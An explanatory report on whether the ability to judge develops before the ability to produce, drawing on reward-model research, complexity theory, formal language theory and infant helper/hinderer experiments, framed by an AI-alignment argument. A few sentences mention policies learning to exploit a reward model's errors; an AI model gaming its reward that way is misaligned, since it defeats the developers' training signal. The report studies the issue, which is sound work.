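# Does the ability to judge develop before the ability to produce, in humans and machines?

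## The claim, and what would count as testing it

People can often tell a good result from a bad one even when they can't produce a good one themselves. A concertgoer can hear a wrong note in a sonata they couldn't play. A toddler who barely speaks may still fetch the right shoes when a parent asks. Psychologists, linguists and computer scientists have all studied this difference, mostly separately and under different names. *Evaluative competence*, or judging, is the ability to tell good outcomes, correct answers or well-formed sentences from bad ones. *Productive competence*, or producing, is the ability to achieve the outcome, give the answer or say the sentence oneself.

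Whether judging develops first matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. In a May 2024 blog post, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that judging is easier than producing, citing child development as one reason. Millidge wrote that people develop a grasp of values, and with it the ability to tell good situations from bad ones, "much earlier and robustly" than the ability to steer events. Young children know very well what they want and notice when things go differently, even in new situations, but they are much worse at getting what they want.

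If machines resemble children in this, an AI system's grasp of human values should carry over to unfamiliar situations at least as far as its capabilities, meaning its skill at getting things done. Many alignment researchers have feared the reverse. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares wrote that capabilities generalise better than alignment and that any workable plan will probably have to deal with this. Millidge also had other reasons to expect values to carry over this far, such as that checking a proof is easier than finding one. Whether a system with good judgement would act on it is a separate question.

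Millidge relied on common observation for the part about children and cited no experiments. The post grew out of a passing remark about machines in *RLHF Workflow*, a 2024 technical report on training chatbots. In it, Dong, Xiong and colleagues conjectured that "the reward model (discriminator) usually generalizes better than the policy (generator)". They were trying to explain why small scoring networks had proved so useful in training larger ones. The remark makes little sense without some idea of how a language model is made.

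### Training a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. During training, an algorithm changes those strengths, or weights, whenever the network makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides the process into stages, beginning with pretraining, in which developers feed the network an enormous amount of text over weeks or months. The network learns to predict the word most likely to come next, as CSET's *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs* explains. More precisely, at each step it assigns a probability to every token it has, where a token is a word or piece of a word. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

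Pretraining produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use and can produce harmful text. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of material. In supervised fine-tuning, that material is examples of the output they want. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and the training procedure rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. A program can often check answers in mathematics or computer code. Most conversational answers can't be checked this way, so the reward comes from human preferences, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

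People are too slow and expensive to grade every answer, so developers train a second network to predict their verdicts. This second network is the *reward model*, and the network that writes the answers is the *policy*. (A *discriminator*, in the older sense of the word, is a network that learns to tell real examples from those that another network, the generator, has made. Dong and colleagues use the pair of terms more loosely.) They built one of their reward models from a fine-tuned language model by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the score. The training data were pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the preferred one. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that people prefer A is

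P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean even odds of being preferred, and a two-point lead means about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the actual preferences as probable as possible.

This kind of judge starts as a copy of a network that can already write, so comparing it with the policy gives no evidence about which ability came first. The comparison may still be good evidence about which one handles new material better.

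### Earlier, and more robust

Millidge's sentence combines two claims. The first is that a learner can judge something before being able to produce it, and the second is that judgement holds up better than production when conditions change. Either could be true without the other. For example, a tourist might learn to recognise a Greek greeting days before being able to say it, but later fail to recognise it in a different accent while still saying it well.

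The alignment argument depends mainly on the second claim. People will use finished systems in situations unlike those in training, and the system's judgement must still work there, however early it appeared. The order in which the abilities develop is at best indirect evidence that it will. One would also have to show that abilities which appear early are easy to learn, and that abilities which are easy to learn generalise well.

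"Robust" is also ambiguous. It can mean coping with unfamiliar material, which is what Millidge had in mind with children in new situations. It can mean surviving later training on something else, or withstanding a search for weak spots, as when a policy learns to write whatever its reward model overrates. A judge that copes well with unfamiliar material could still do badly under such a search.

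### What counts as judging

The research that bears on the claim measures at least six different things, all of which somebody has treated as judging.

| Kind of judging | Everyday example |
|---|---|
| Looking longer | A baby stares at a helium balloon that rises instead of falling |
| Preferring one character | A toddler holds out her arms to one visitor and not to the other |
| Understanding a sentence | A child hears "give Grandpa the book" and does so |
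| Calling a sentence wrong | A four-year-old tells her father that nobody says "unsqueezed" |
| Verifying an answer | A shopper counts the change and finds it correct |
| Scoring an outcome | A diner gives a meal four stars out of five |

Only preferring and scoring have much to do with value. Looking longer shows, at most, that a baby expected something else, and a baby can be surprised by a pleasant event. According to *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain*, psychologists disagree even about whether babies look longer because of real expectations about objects and people or because of simpler features of the display. They also disagree about whether a baby who looks longer has only detected a surprise or also wants to explain it.

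Linguists' closest equivalent to Millidge's contrast is a *comprehension–production asymmetry*, a difference in either direction between what a speaker understands and what the same speaker can say. This report includes comprehension because it is the receptive half of language, although understanding a sentence is not really judging it.

*Verification*, deciding whether a proposed answer is correct, can be easier than *generation*, producing an answer without seeing any candidates, for several unrelated reasons. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates three cases in which language models verify better than they generate. In the factual case, recognising a name is easier than recalling it. In the computational case, checking a solution takes less work than searching for one. In the aesthetic case, a reader can see that Shakespeare is brilliant but cannot write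 like him. A gap between verification and generation in one case is weak evidence for a gap in another, and it isn't obvious which case judging human values most resembles.

Millidge's own example, a child who knows what it wants, doesn't fit any of the six rows very well. A two-year-old can hardly be mistaken about wanting a biscuit, so being "very good" at knowing this is not much of an achievement. An aligned AI system would have to learn what *other* people value, which it could get wrong. The *helper/hinderer task* is closer to this. An infant watches one character help a third and another obstruct it, and the experimenter then tests whether the infant prefers one of the first two.

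### The conditions of a fair test

A fair test of whether judging develops before producing has to measure both abilities on the same content, in the same learner. If children understood simple sentences at two and tied their shoelaces at five, that wouldn't show which ability develops first, because sentences and shoelaces have so little to do with each other. Millidge's comparison between assessing situations in general and steering outcomes in general doesn't meet this condition either.

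Davidson and colleagues show what it takes to meet that requirement. They invented 25 facts for each of six subjects, so that no model could have come across them before. One was that something called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained each model on ten paraphrases of every fact, then asked it an open question (what is the cure?) and yes/no questions about the right cure and a wrong one. None of the questions had appeared in training.

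According to *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026), researchers usually test a language model either as a listener or as a speaker, and often read the result as competence in general. Some studies of children test both abilities. *Children Use Statistics and Semantics in the Retreat from Overgeneralization* used the same 48 verbs for a speaking task and a judging task, with forms such as "unsqueeze". The judging task needed twice as many trials, because the rating of each odd form had to be compared with a rating of the plain verb, and the experimenters split it into two sessions to avoid tiring the children.

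A harder condition concerns *task demands*, the difficulties of a test, such as reaching, remembering or following instructions, that are not part of the ability it is meant to measure. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) use arithmetic to distinguish them from plain difficulty. Larger numbers make a sum harder, while putting the sum in a story changes the task demands. The idea rests on an old distinction between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, what a learner does with it on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from this that neither passing nor failing a single test settles whether a learner has a capacity.

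In a well-known experiment, an experimenter hides a toy in place A, the infant finds it, and after some repetitions the experimenter hides it in place B while the infant watches. Nine-month-olds often reach for A again. Yet infants of eight months look longer when somebody retrieves a toy from the wrong place, as if they knew where it should have been. One explanation is that reaching makes extra demands, because the infant has to remember B through a delay and suppress the habit of reaching for A. Removing the delay does reduce the errors. But Dunn and Bremner (2019), in *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*, note that infants make the error even with the toy in plain view, which is hard for any account based on memory to explain. In their own experiment, with 48 nine-month-olds, few infants made the error when the experimenter looked towards B. Dunn and Bremner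 concluded from the infants' glances at the experimenter that infants expect the toy to be where they search for it. If so, the infants who reached for A did not know better, and we cannot assume that task demands explain every failure to act.

Task demands can also affect judging. Researchers can record what a child says, but they have to infer what the child understood from a further task, and *Coloring Book* warns that the task may misrepresent what the child knows. Asking a young child whether a sentence is correct is more demanding still, because the child has to think about language as well as use it. *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason researchers generally track young children's language by what they say. Looking tasks are much less demanding, since the child doesn't have to respond on purpose. The Dutch study *Production Before Comprehension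 in the Emergence of Transitive Constructions* therefore tested understanding in two ways, with a looking task and a picture-choice task, alongside a parallel speaking task.

Hu and Frank gave 13 open language models digit puzzles and trick questions, and scored them both on the answers they wrote and on a forced choice, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options. The gap in favour of forced choice tended to be larger in smaller models, though the trend was not statistically significant for the trick questions. They also tested one model at ten stages of its training, and it succeeded on the digit puzzles earlier under forced choice. Someone who labelled forced choice "judging" and the written answer "producing" would conclude that judging comes first. Hu and Frank instead describe the two as tests of one ability, because both draw on the same set of probabilities.

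In one of their questions, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, though $3 is the tempting answer. A model might give $1.50 a probability of 6% and $3 a probability of 5%, with the rest scattered over other replies. It would pass a forced choice between the two every time, but write the correct answer only about six times in a hundred. The two scores alone don't show whether such a model has learned to judge before it can produce or has half-learned one thing.

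Guessing also affects the comparison, because it gets half of all yes/no questions right and almost no open ones. Suppose a model scores 75% on yes/no questions and 45% on open questions about the same facts. Guessing alone would score 50% on the yes/no questions, so the model has covered half the distance from guessing to a perfect score. On the open questions it has covered 45% of that distance. Correcting for guessing therefore reduces the gap from 30 points to about five.

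The allowance for guessing also depends on the mix of questions. If nine candidates in ten are wrong, a model that always answers "no" will score 90%. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract the score of the better constant answer. With α for the share of wrong candidates:

corrected verification = raw verification − max(α, 1 − α)

When half the candidates are wrong, the corrected score can't exceed 0.5, so it still needs rescaling before it can be compared with a score for open questions. The wrong candidates also have to be plausible, because rejecting "banana" as the capital of France takes less knowledge than rejecting "London".

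Subtracting chance doesn't remove every shortcut either. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes a small model trained to pick the correct option in multiple-choice tests without seeing the question. The model did far better than chance on several popular tests, presumably because wrong options often look different from right ones.

Which ability counts as first also depends on the standard used for each. A common standard for children's speech, proposed by the psychologist Roger Brown in 1973, counts a form as acquired once a child supplies it in at least 90% of the places that require it. In looking experiments, researchers usually credit infants with an ability if the group looks reliably longer, on average, at one scene than at another. Under these two standards, abilities that grow at the same pace could appear to develop years apart.

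## Why judging could be easier to learn than producing, and when it is not

Computer scientists have good reasons to expect that checking an answer is easier than finding one, and people often use those reasons to explain why children or neural networks judge better than they produce. But if a task is easier because it takes less computing or because the test is more generous, a learner will not necessarily master it sooner. On some tasks, judging is also harder than producing.

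### Checking a route and finding one

Suppose a map shows ten towns with roads between some of them, and a traveller wants a round trip that visits every town exactly once, which mathematicians call a Hamiltonian cycle. The traveller can quickly check a proposed trip by confirming that every town appears once and that a road joins each town to the next, which takes one road check per town. Finding a trip is much harder. There are 181,440 possible round trips through ten towns and about 60 million billion through twenty. Clever methods skip most of them, but the running time of every known method that works on all maps still grows extremely fast as towns are added.

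Computer scientists sort problems by how fast the running time grows with the size of the input, n. The class P contains problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. The class NP contains problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Everything in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains problems outside P, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no method can find Hamiltonian cycles quickly on every map.

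Millidge's remark that checking a proof is easier than finding one belongs to this family of arguments. It is a good argument about computing time, but it doesn't involve learning. A programmer who can write the checker also knows how to write a finder, since it takes only a few more lines of code to make the computer try every order of the towns and check each one. The program would finish in well under a second on ten towns, and the programmer lacks only the time to run it on large maps.

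The argument also concerns worst cases. Even if no fast method works on every map, one might work on nearly all the maps that come up in practice, and children and networks only have to handle the cases they encounter.

A version of the argument applies to language models, which do a limited amount of computing for each token they write. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work according to which shallow networks can often verify answers, while planning and writing long answers takes more computing. That work concerns what a network of a given size could ever do, not how many examples it would need to learn it.

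Judging can take far less computation than producing without being easier to learn. A website checks a password instantly, while a thief might need centuries to guess it. But anyone who learns to recognise the right password without the website's help has learned the password and can type it, so they gain both abilities at the same time.

### One right answer among many

Judging can also look easier simply because there are fewer options to choose from. Suppose a language model gives every possible answer a score and picks an answer with probability proportional to e^score, where e is about 2.718. The right answer scores 2 points more than each of its N rivals. Then

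P(right answer) = e² / (e² + N)

The model picks the right answer 88% of the time against one rival, but only 0.7% of the time against 999. The 88% matches the earlier figure for a reward model with a two-point lead, because the reward-model formula is this formula with N = 1. As with the question about the chair and the coat, the same knowledge looks like good judging in one test and a failure to produce in the other.

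This could easily make judging seem to develop before producing. If the lead grew steadily from zero during training, the model would reach 75% on the two-way choice when the lead was 1.1 points, but would not reach 75% against 999 rivals until the lead was 8. A graph of the two scores would show judging well ahead of producing, although the model had only been learning one thing.

Always taking the highest-scoring answer would fix the problem for this imaginary model, but it would help a realistic model less, because its scores contain mistakes. Suppose the model ranks the right answer above any given rival 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. The right answer would then beat all 999 rivals on only about one question in 23,000. Real mistakes tend to cluster on the same questions, so the right answer would win much more often than that. But a producer still has to reject the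 most tempting wrong answer, while a judge in a two-way test usually faces a more ordinary one.

The same arithmetic can make either judging or producing look more robust, depending on how the loss is measured. If unfamiliar material cuts the lead from 2 points to 1, success on the two-way choice falls from 88% to 73%, and success against 999 rivals falls from 0.7% to 0.3%. Judging loses more in percentage points, 15 compared with less than half a point for producing. But producing loses almost two-thirds of its successes, while judging loses only about a sixth.

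### A simple judge as a guide to learning

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make an argument about learning itself to explain a puzzle in the training of language models. Developers can use pairs of answers, with the preferred one marked, in two ways. They can adjust the policy directly to make preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones, most famously with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Alternatively, they can use RLHF, which first trains a reward model on the pairs and then trains the policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF usually gives better results. This is odd, because the reward model can't contain any information about people's preferences that wasn't already in the pairs or in the network it started from.

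In fact, Swamy and colleagues proved that under ideal conditions the detour makes no difference. Every policy already contains a way of scoring answers, namely the logarithm of the probability it gives to the whole answer:

score(answer) = log P(token 1) + log P(token 2) + … + log P(last token)

Each probability here depends on the prompt and the preceding tokens. Training a policy directly on the pairs therefore amounts to training a reward model of this form. If the separate reward model can express exactly the same scores as the policy, and training always finds the best fit, both methods produce the same policy.

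They did not end there in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained small open models called Pythia to write summaries, using the same starting network, the same pairs and the same training objective for both routes. For the detour, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. GPT-4o, a larger language model, then compared the results with summaries written by people. The conference version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these figures for a model with 1.4 billion weights:

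| Training on preferences | Share of comparisons won against the human summary |
|---|---|
| None | 26.2% |
| Direct, one pass | 49.7% |
| Direct, two passes | 52.2% |
| Through a reward model | 56.1% |
| Direct, then through a reward model | 59.3% |

The last row is the most surprising because the policy had already learned from the same pairs as the judge, yet the judge could still improve it.

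Swamy and colleagues suggest this happens because, for many tasks, the rule for scoring answers is simpler than the rule for writing good ones. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple rules, even when the networks are large enough to learn complicated ones. The reward model can therefore learn a good scoring rule from a limited number of pairs. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to do well under that rule, which excludes the many policies that no simple rule would favour. Direct training must use the same few pairs to select from all policies.

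For example, judging a path through a maze requires knowing that it should reach the exit without going through a wall, which someone could learn from a handful of good and bad paths. Walking the maze is harder because one needs to know which way to turn at every junction.

Swamy and colleagues proved one step of this argument. Suppose the reward model is limited to simple rules. Training it first and then using it to train the policy leads to the same policy as direct training limited to the policies best suited to some simple rule, provided the network can represent those policies. Swamy and colleagues know of no practical way to limit the policies like this except by training the reward model first.

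The proof assumes that scoring is simpler than writing and that simple rules need fewer examples. The P versus NP argument can't justify these assumptions. When judge and writer are networks of the same kind, there are as many possible judges as possible writers, so the standard theory predicts that both need the same number of examples. The belief that networks favour simple rules is based instead on many observations, which researchers explain in several competing ways.

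Some evidence suggests that scoring is simpler than writing, at least for summaries. A reward model with 1.4 billion weights picked the best of several summaries about as well as one with 6.9 billion. Making the model that writes the summaries larger did improve the results.

Swamy and colleagues also tried to remove the advantage of the detour through a scorer. They first asked for summaries of only two words, so short that writing them should be no harder than scoring them. The detour raised the success rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. They then replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words a summary shares, in order, with one particular human summary that the model cannot see. As in the password case, a network that had learned the hidden summary well enough to score by it could also write it out. Here the detour didn't help, and the average score went from 0.354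 to 0.352. A second pass of direct training raised the score to 0.358, so there had been room for improvement.

They also tested other explanations. Giving the policy nearly three times as many texts to practise on raised its success only from 56.1% to 56.6%. The advantage remained when all the answers in the pairs came from a single model, so it did not depend on a wide variety of answers.

One of the rival explanations was the conjecture from Dong and colleagues that reward models generalise better than policies. Separate reward models did judge summaries from a new source better than scores read off a policy, but they had a closely matching advantage on familiar material. Swamy and colleagues concluded that better generalisation couldn't be the root cause, because something must already have made the reward models better on familiar material. They added that policies often learn to exploit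 the errors of reward models, so neither seems to generalise all that well.

This is the best theoretical case that judging takes fewer examples to learn than producing. Its evidence comes from small models, tested mostly on a single task and scored by another AI model. Developers also train the judge first in this procedure, so the results don't show whether a learner left to itself would learn to judge before it learned to produce.

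### Learning to judge without learning to produce

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that a network which scores answers by its probability of writing them can be a good judge without first becoming a good writer.

They compared two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model has an extra layer that outputs a score, like the ones described earlier. An implicit reward model has no such layer. Its score depends on how much more probable an answer has become since training began:

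score(answer) = β × log(probability now / probability at the start)

Here β is a fixed positive number. Suppose a network initially gives the correct answers to a problem a combined probability of one in a billion. Training triples the probability of each correct answer and leaves the probabilities of the wrong ones almost unchanged. Every correct answer now scores higher than every wrong one, so the network is a perfect judge, but it will still write a correct answer only about three times in a billion.

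More generally, Razin and colleagues showed that a network can score every correct answer at least δ above every wrong one while its chance of writing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). This limit is about 22,000 when δ is 0.1 and β is 0.01, the value of β in their main experiments. But the limit stays the same as problems get bigger, while the chance of guessing a correct answer may shrink towards zero. The proof shows that such networks are possible, but not that training will produce one.

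They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every town exactly once. For each of 1,000 training maps and 200 test maps, all with ten towns, they paired a correct round trip with an incorrect one. A Pythia model with a billion weights learned to prefer the correct trips. As an implicit reward model, it ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, slightly more than the 98.0% for an explicit reward model. But it couldn't write a correct round trip for any map, including those it had trained on.

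This is a clear case of judging without producing, but the test favored judging because the model had trained only on comparisons. With just one attempt per map, random guessing would very probably have scored zero too, so the result shows that the model was not a competent producer but doesn't rule out that it was slightly better than guessing. The failure has little to do with P versus NP, since exhaustive search solves a ten-town map almost at once and the network hadn't learned to search.

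In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed. Both kinds became perfect on the original wording. When the replies were reworded without changing their meaning, such as "certainly" for "yes", the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

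This is probably because the possible next words share a fixed total probability, so training that makes "yes" more probable at some point in a reply can make "certainly" less probable there. An explicit model's score instead depends on the network's internal representation of the whole reply, which tends to be similar for replies with similar meanings.

With larger models and more realistic data, explicit models again usually did better when the answers were reworded or translated into French or Spanish. But when the subject changed, for example from general chat to mathematics or code, implicit models did as well or better. So two judges with the same origin and training data can differ greatly in robustness, and which is more robust depends on what changes.

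Swamy and colleagues think implicit judges do worse because learning to write is difficult, whereas Razin and colleagues think they pay too much attention to particular words. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment supports the second explanation, because there the implicit judge's inability to write did not hurt its judging. But it isn't obvious why attention to words would matter less in two-word summaries, where the advantage of a separate judge nearly vanished. Both explanations could be partly right.

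### When producing is easier

Formal language theory, the mathematical study of strings of symbols and the rules that generate them, has many cases in which producing is easier. In this field a language is just a set of valid strings, and a grammar is a set of rules for making them. Here is a small grammar for brackets:

1. is valid.
2. A valid string inside a pair of brackets is valid.
3. Two valid strings side by side are valid.

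A producer of balanced brackets can write `()`, then `()()`, and so on forever without making a mistake or understanding nesting. A judge must handle any string it is given, such as `(()))(()`. This has four opening and four closing brackets, but it's invalid because the fifth symbol closes a bracket that was never opened.

Judging whether a string of brackets is valid is only slightly more work than writing a valid one, but the difference can grow with the complexity of the grammar. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (Peyrichou, 2026) compares the two tasks across several classes of grammar. With the simplest grammars, both take time proportional to the length of the string. The bracket rules belong to a richer class, the context-free grammars. For these, a program can produce a string in time roughly proportional to its length, while a standard method for recognising one takes time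 proportional to the cube of its length. With the most general grammars, no program can tell in every case whether a string is valid. For example, writing a computer program that eventually stops is easy, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop.

Producing can be easier than judging even with the Hamiltonian cycle. Razin and colleagues made their maps by laying down a round trip through all the towns and then adding other roads at random. It is easy to produce a map with a round trip this way, but deciding whether somebody else's map has one is a famously hard problem.

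Producing can be easier than judging, according to Peyrichou, because a judge must handle whatever string it is given, while a producer may be free to choose. But judging can be easier when the producer has to meet some requirement. For instance, arranging all the words in a given bag into a grammatical sentence can be as hard as finding a Hamiltonian cycle, while checking the finished sentence remains quick. Speakers usually face such a requirement because they have something particular to say.

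Similar results exist for learning. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) proved in *Language Generation in the Limit* that if a language comes from a list of candidates, even an infinite one, a learner who sees only valid strings, one after another, can eventually produce new strings that are always valid. The learner often can't work out which language it is. E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 that identifying the language from valid strings alone is impossible even for some simple families of languages, as *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) recounts.

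Producing can sometimes be easier to learn than judging. Suppose the secret rule is either "every whole number is valid" or "every whole number from some negative limit upwards is valid". A producer can always name a positive number larger than any seen so far, and it will be valid under every candidate rule. Now suppose a judge must decide whether a writer who produces all the whole numbers is making mistakes. If the valid examples so far go down to −40, the limit could be −40, and the writer is often wrong, or there could be no limit, and the writer is always right. Further examples may go down to −50 or −500, but the judge still can't tell whether there is a limit.

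Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, proved that judging a writer's whole output in this way is possible exactly when identifying the language is possible, which is rare. But if the judge also sees invalid strings labelled as such, judging is always possible in the end. In the number example, the judge can trust the writer until one of the writer's numbers appears with the label "wrong". Karbasi and colleagues take this as support for training on human feedback, which supplies examples of bad answers as well as good ones.

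These proofs count a learner as successful even if it produces only part of the language. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) gives the example of a learner that writes only strings of even length when every string is valid. According to *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan's own method seems to leave out much of the language to become reliable. The proofs also allow unlimited examples. In a later paper with the same main title as Kleinberg and Mullainathan's, *Language Generation in the Limit* (2025), Arenas, Barceló and colleagues found that the number of examples needed is infeasible even for context-free languages and the simpler regular ones. So the theory shows that producing doesn't always depend on judging, but it doesn't show that producers learn quickly.

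### Flaws that are hard to find

Judging can be harder than producing when the judge has only the finished product to go on. A baker can make a cake without nuts by leaving them out, but a guest can't tell by looking whether a cake contains nuts, and may need a laboratory test.

Software has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose a program fails on only one of 2^64 possible inputs. A tester who knew nothing about how the program worked would need nearly 600 years to try every input at a billion per second, while a programmer who had planted the fault would know where it was.

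A Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every point exactly once, is easy to check because any flaw must lie in one of a few visible steps. Checking that a round trip is the shortest possible is harder because the answer depends on all the other possible trips. Judging that an outcome is good is often like checking for the shortest trip, since "good" may mean that nothing important has gone wrong anywhere, or that no better option was available. A single serious fault is enough to show that an outcome is bad, but there may be no equally short way to show that it is good. The producer can sometimes help by leaving evidence, as an electrician does by photographing the wiring before closing the wall.

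### Which direction to expect

The arguments suggest that the easier ability depends on the task and on what the learner gets to see.

| | Judging should be easier | Producing should be easier |
|---|---|---|
| What the producer must deliver | An answer that meets a demanding requirement | Any valid answer |
| Where the flaws are | Visible in the answer | Hidden, or spread over many situations |
| Examples available | Good and bad, with labels | Good ones only |
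| Knowledge needed | A short rule for judging, but a long search or many separate choices for producing | A safe recipe for producing, but a full knowledge of the rules for judging |

When judging requires knowing the answer itself, as with passwords and ROUGE-L, neither ability should have much of a lead.

Judgments about human values are probably easy to learn in some cases and hard in others. Most people can spot a cruel remark at once, and a language model has plenty of labelled examples to learn from. But the effects of a new drug or a tax reform may take years to appear, and people may disagree about them even then. A learner could therefore judge remarks well long before it could write a tactful one, and still judge reforms poorly.

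## Do infants prefer helpers to hinderers?

Six-month-old infants can't open a box for anyone or hand back a dropped ball. If they prefer someone who does these things to someone who gets in the way, they can judge at least one kind of social act long before they can perform it. The psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported such a preference in 2007, using what became the best-known helper/hinderer task. Many researchers took the result as evidence that people start judging others in their first year of life, but the largest attempt to repeat the study found no preference.

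### The hill experiment

Each infant sat on a parent's lap and watched a puppet show. A wooden shape with eyes, the climber, started at the bottom of a hill, reached a ledge partway up, then tried the steeper slope above it and slid back. On its last attempt, a second shape appeared. In one version, a helper came from below and pushed the climber to the top. In the other, a hinderer, which differed from the helper in shape and colour, came from above and pushed the climber back down.

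The experimenters showed the infant both versions repeatedly until it grew bored, a procedure called habituation. They timed how long the infant looked at each showing and stopped once its looking time had fallen by about half. Then, in a test called *manual choice*, someone held out the helper and the hinderer, and the experimenters recorded which one the infant reached for.

All 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper, and so did 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds. If the infants had reached at random, at least 26 of the 28 would choose the helper in only about one of every 660,000 experiments.

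The infants might have liked shapes that push things upwards. To check this, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed other infants the same two shapes pushing an inanimate ball up or down the hill. These infants preferred neither shape. In another experiment with a neutral character, infants chose the helper over the neutral character and the neutral character over the hinderer, which suggests that they both liked helpers and disliked hinderers.

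The experimenters also measured *looking time*. After the show, the climber approached either the helper or the hinderer. Ten-month-olds looked longer when it approached the hinderer, as if they hadn't expected it to. Six-month-olds looked about equally long in both cases. So the younger infants preferred the helper themselves but gave no sign of expecting the climber to do the same.

### Other scenes and finer distinctions

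Researchers soon found similar preferences in other scenes. In one, a puppet struggles to open a box with a toy inside, and a second puppet either helps or interferes. In another, a puppet drops a ball, and a second puppet either returns it or doesn't. *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) reviews this work, including studies of aggression and fairness. In those studies, infants preferred victims over attackers, characters who shielded a victim over those who stood by, and characters who shared equally over those who didn't. When researchers measured looking instead of reaching, they found a preference for helpers in three-month-olds.

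Some experiments separated what a character did from what it meant to do. Infants preferred a character that tried and failed to help over one that tried and failed to hinder. They preferred deliberate helpers over accidental ones, and accidental hinderers over deliberate ones. They chose the helper only if it knew what the other character was trying to do. They also preferred a character that treated a former hinderer badly over one that helped it. In *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals* (2023), infants and toddlers watched the same pair of helpers but evaluated them differently, in line with what each age group understood about doing one thing to achieve another.

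If these findings are right, infants are doing something much closer to judging than just liking upward pushes. But the findings all depend on the basic preference for helpers. An experiment on accidental helping has to detect a difference within that preference, so it needs more infants than the hill experiment did, and most of these experiments were small.

### Helping or bouncing

In the original puppet show, the climber bounced when it reached the top but not after the hinderer pushed it down. Scarf and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, suspected that infants found the bouncing fun and reached for whichever character they had seen with it. They tested this with new versions of the show. Infants chose the helper when the climber bounced only at the top, chose the hinderer when it bounced only at the bottom, and had no clear preference when it bounced in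 both places.

Scarf and colleagues argued that the other scenes had similar flaws, because helping usually ends in an eye-catching event that hindering lacks. They thought even the apparent approval of punishment could come from simple associations of this kind.

Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that Scarf's shows had also changed the climber's gaze. In the original, the climber looked steadily up the hill, so infants could see where it wanted to go. Scarf's climber didn't, so infants might not have known that pushing it up was helping. Hamlin varied the gaze and the bouncing separately and found that the gaze mattered. Infants preferred the helper when the climber looked towards its goal, even without the bounce.

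Both results could be correct for the puppet shows used. Infants who can't tell what the climber wants can choose between the puppets only by the bouncing. But if loose eyes are enough to remove the preference, the original result depended on details that no one thought important in 2007 and that other laboratories could easily get wrong.

### Early attempts to repeat the result

Other laboratories got mixed results. Salvadori and colleagues (2015) ran the box scene twice, following the original methods very closely, and found no preference for the helper either time. Cowell and Decety found none in the hill scene with children aged one to two years, and Nighbor and colleagues found none in infants between five and sixteen months. Scola and colleagues did find a preference with the dropped ball, in children between one and three years old. Shimizu and colleagues found a weaker one at 15 to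 18 months, but none in younger infants.

Schlingloff and colleagues took care to avoid the usual complaint that replicators got the procedure wrong. They used animations of the hill scene made by Hamlin and her colleague Brandon Woo. They sent Hamlin videos of 24 practice sessions and began the experiment only after she confirmed that the procedure was close enough to the original. The animations also dealt with both sides of the earlier dispute. In both the helping and hindering versions, the climber's eyes pointed to the top of the hill, and it bounced only on the middle ledge, before anyone had helped or hindered it.

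Sixteen of the 32 infants reached for the helper. They were about 15 months old, older than Hamlin's infants, and saw exactly six showings, whereas Hamlin's watched until they were bored. Their looking time fell by only 22%, so they may not have seen enough. But the infants whose looking time fell most were no more likely than the others to choose the helper. Twenty of the 32 reached for the yellow triangle, whether it had helped or hindered. That may well be chance, which can produce a preference this large in a group of this size.

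Schlingloff and colleagues also reported a *Bayes factor*, which compares how well two hypotheses predicted a result. If infants have no preference, the probability that exactly 16 of 32 choose the helper is 14.0%. The rival hypothesis was that the true share choosing the helper could be anything from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely. Under that hypothesis each of the 33 possible results, from 0 to 32, is equally probable, at 3.0%. So

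Bayes factor = 14.0% / 3.0% ≈ 4.6

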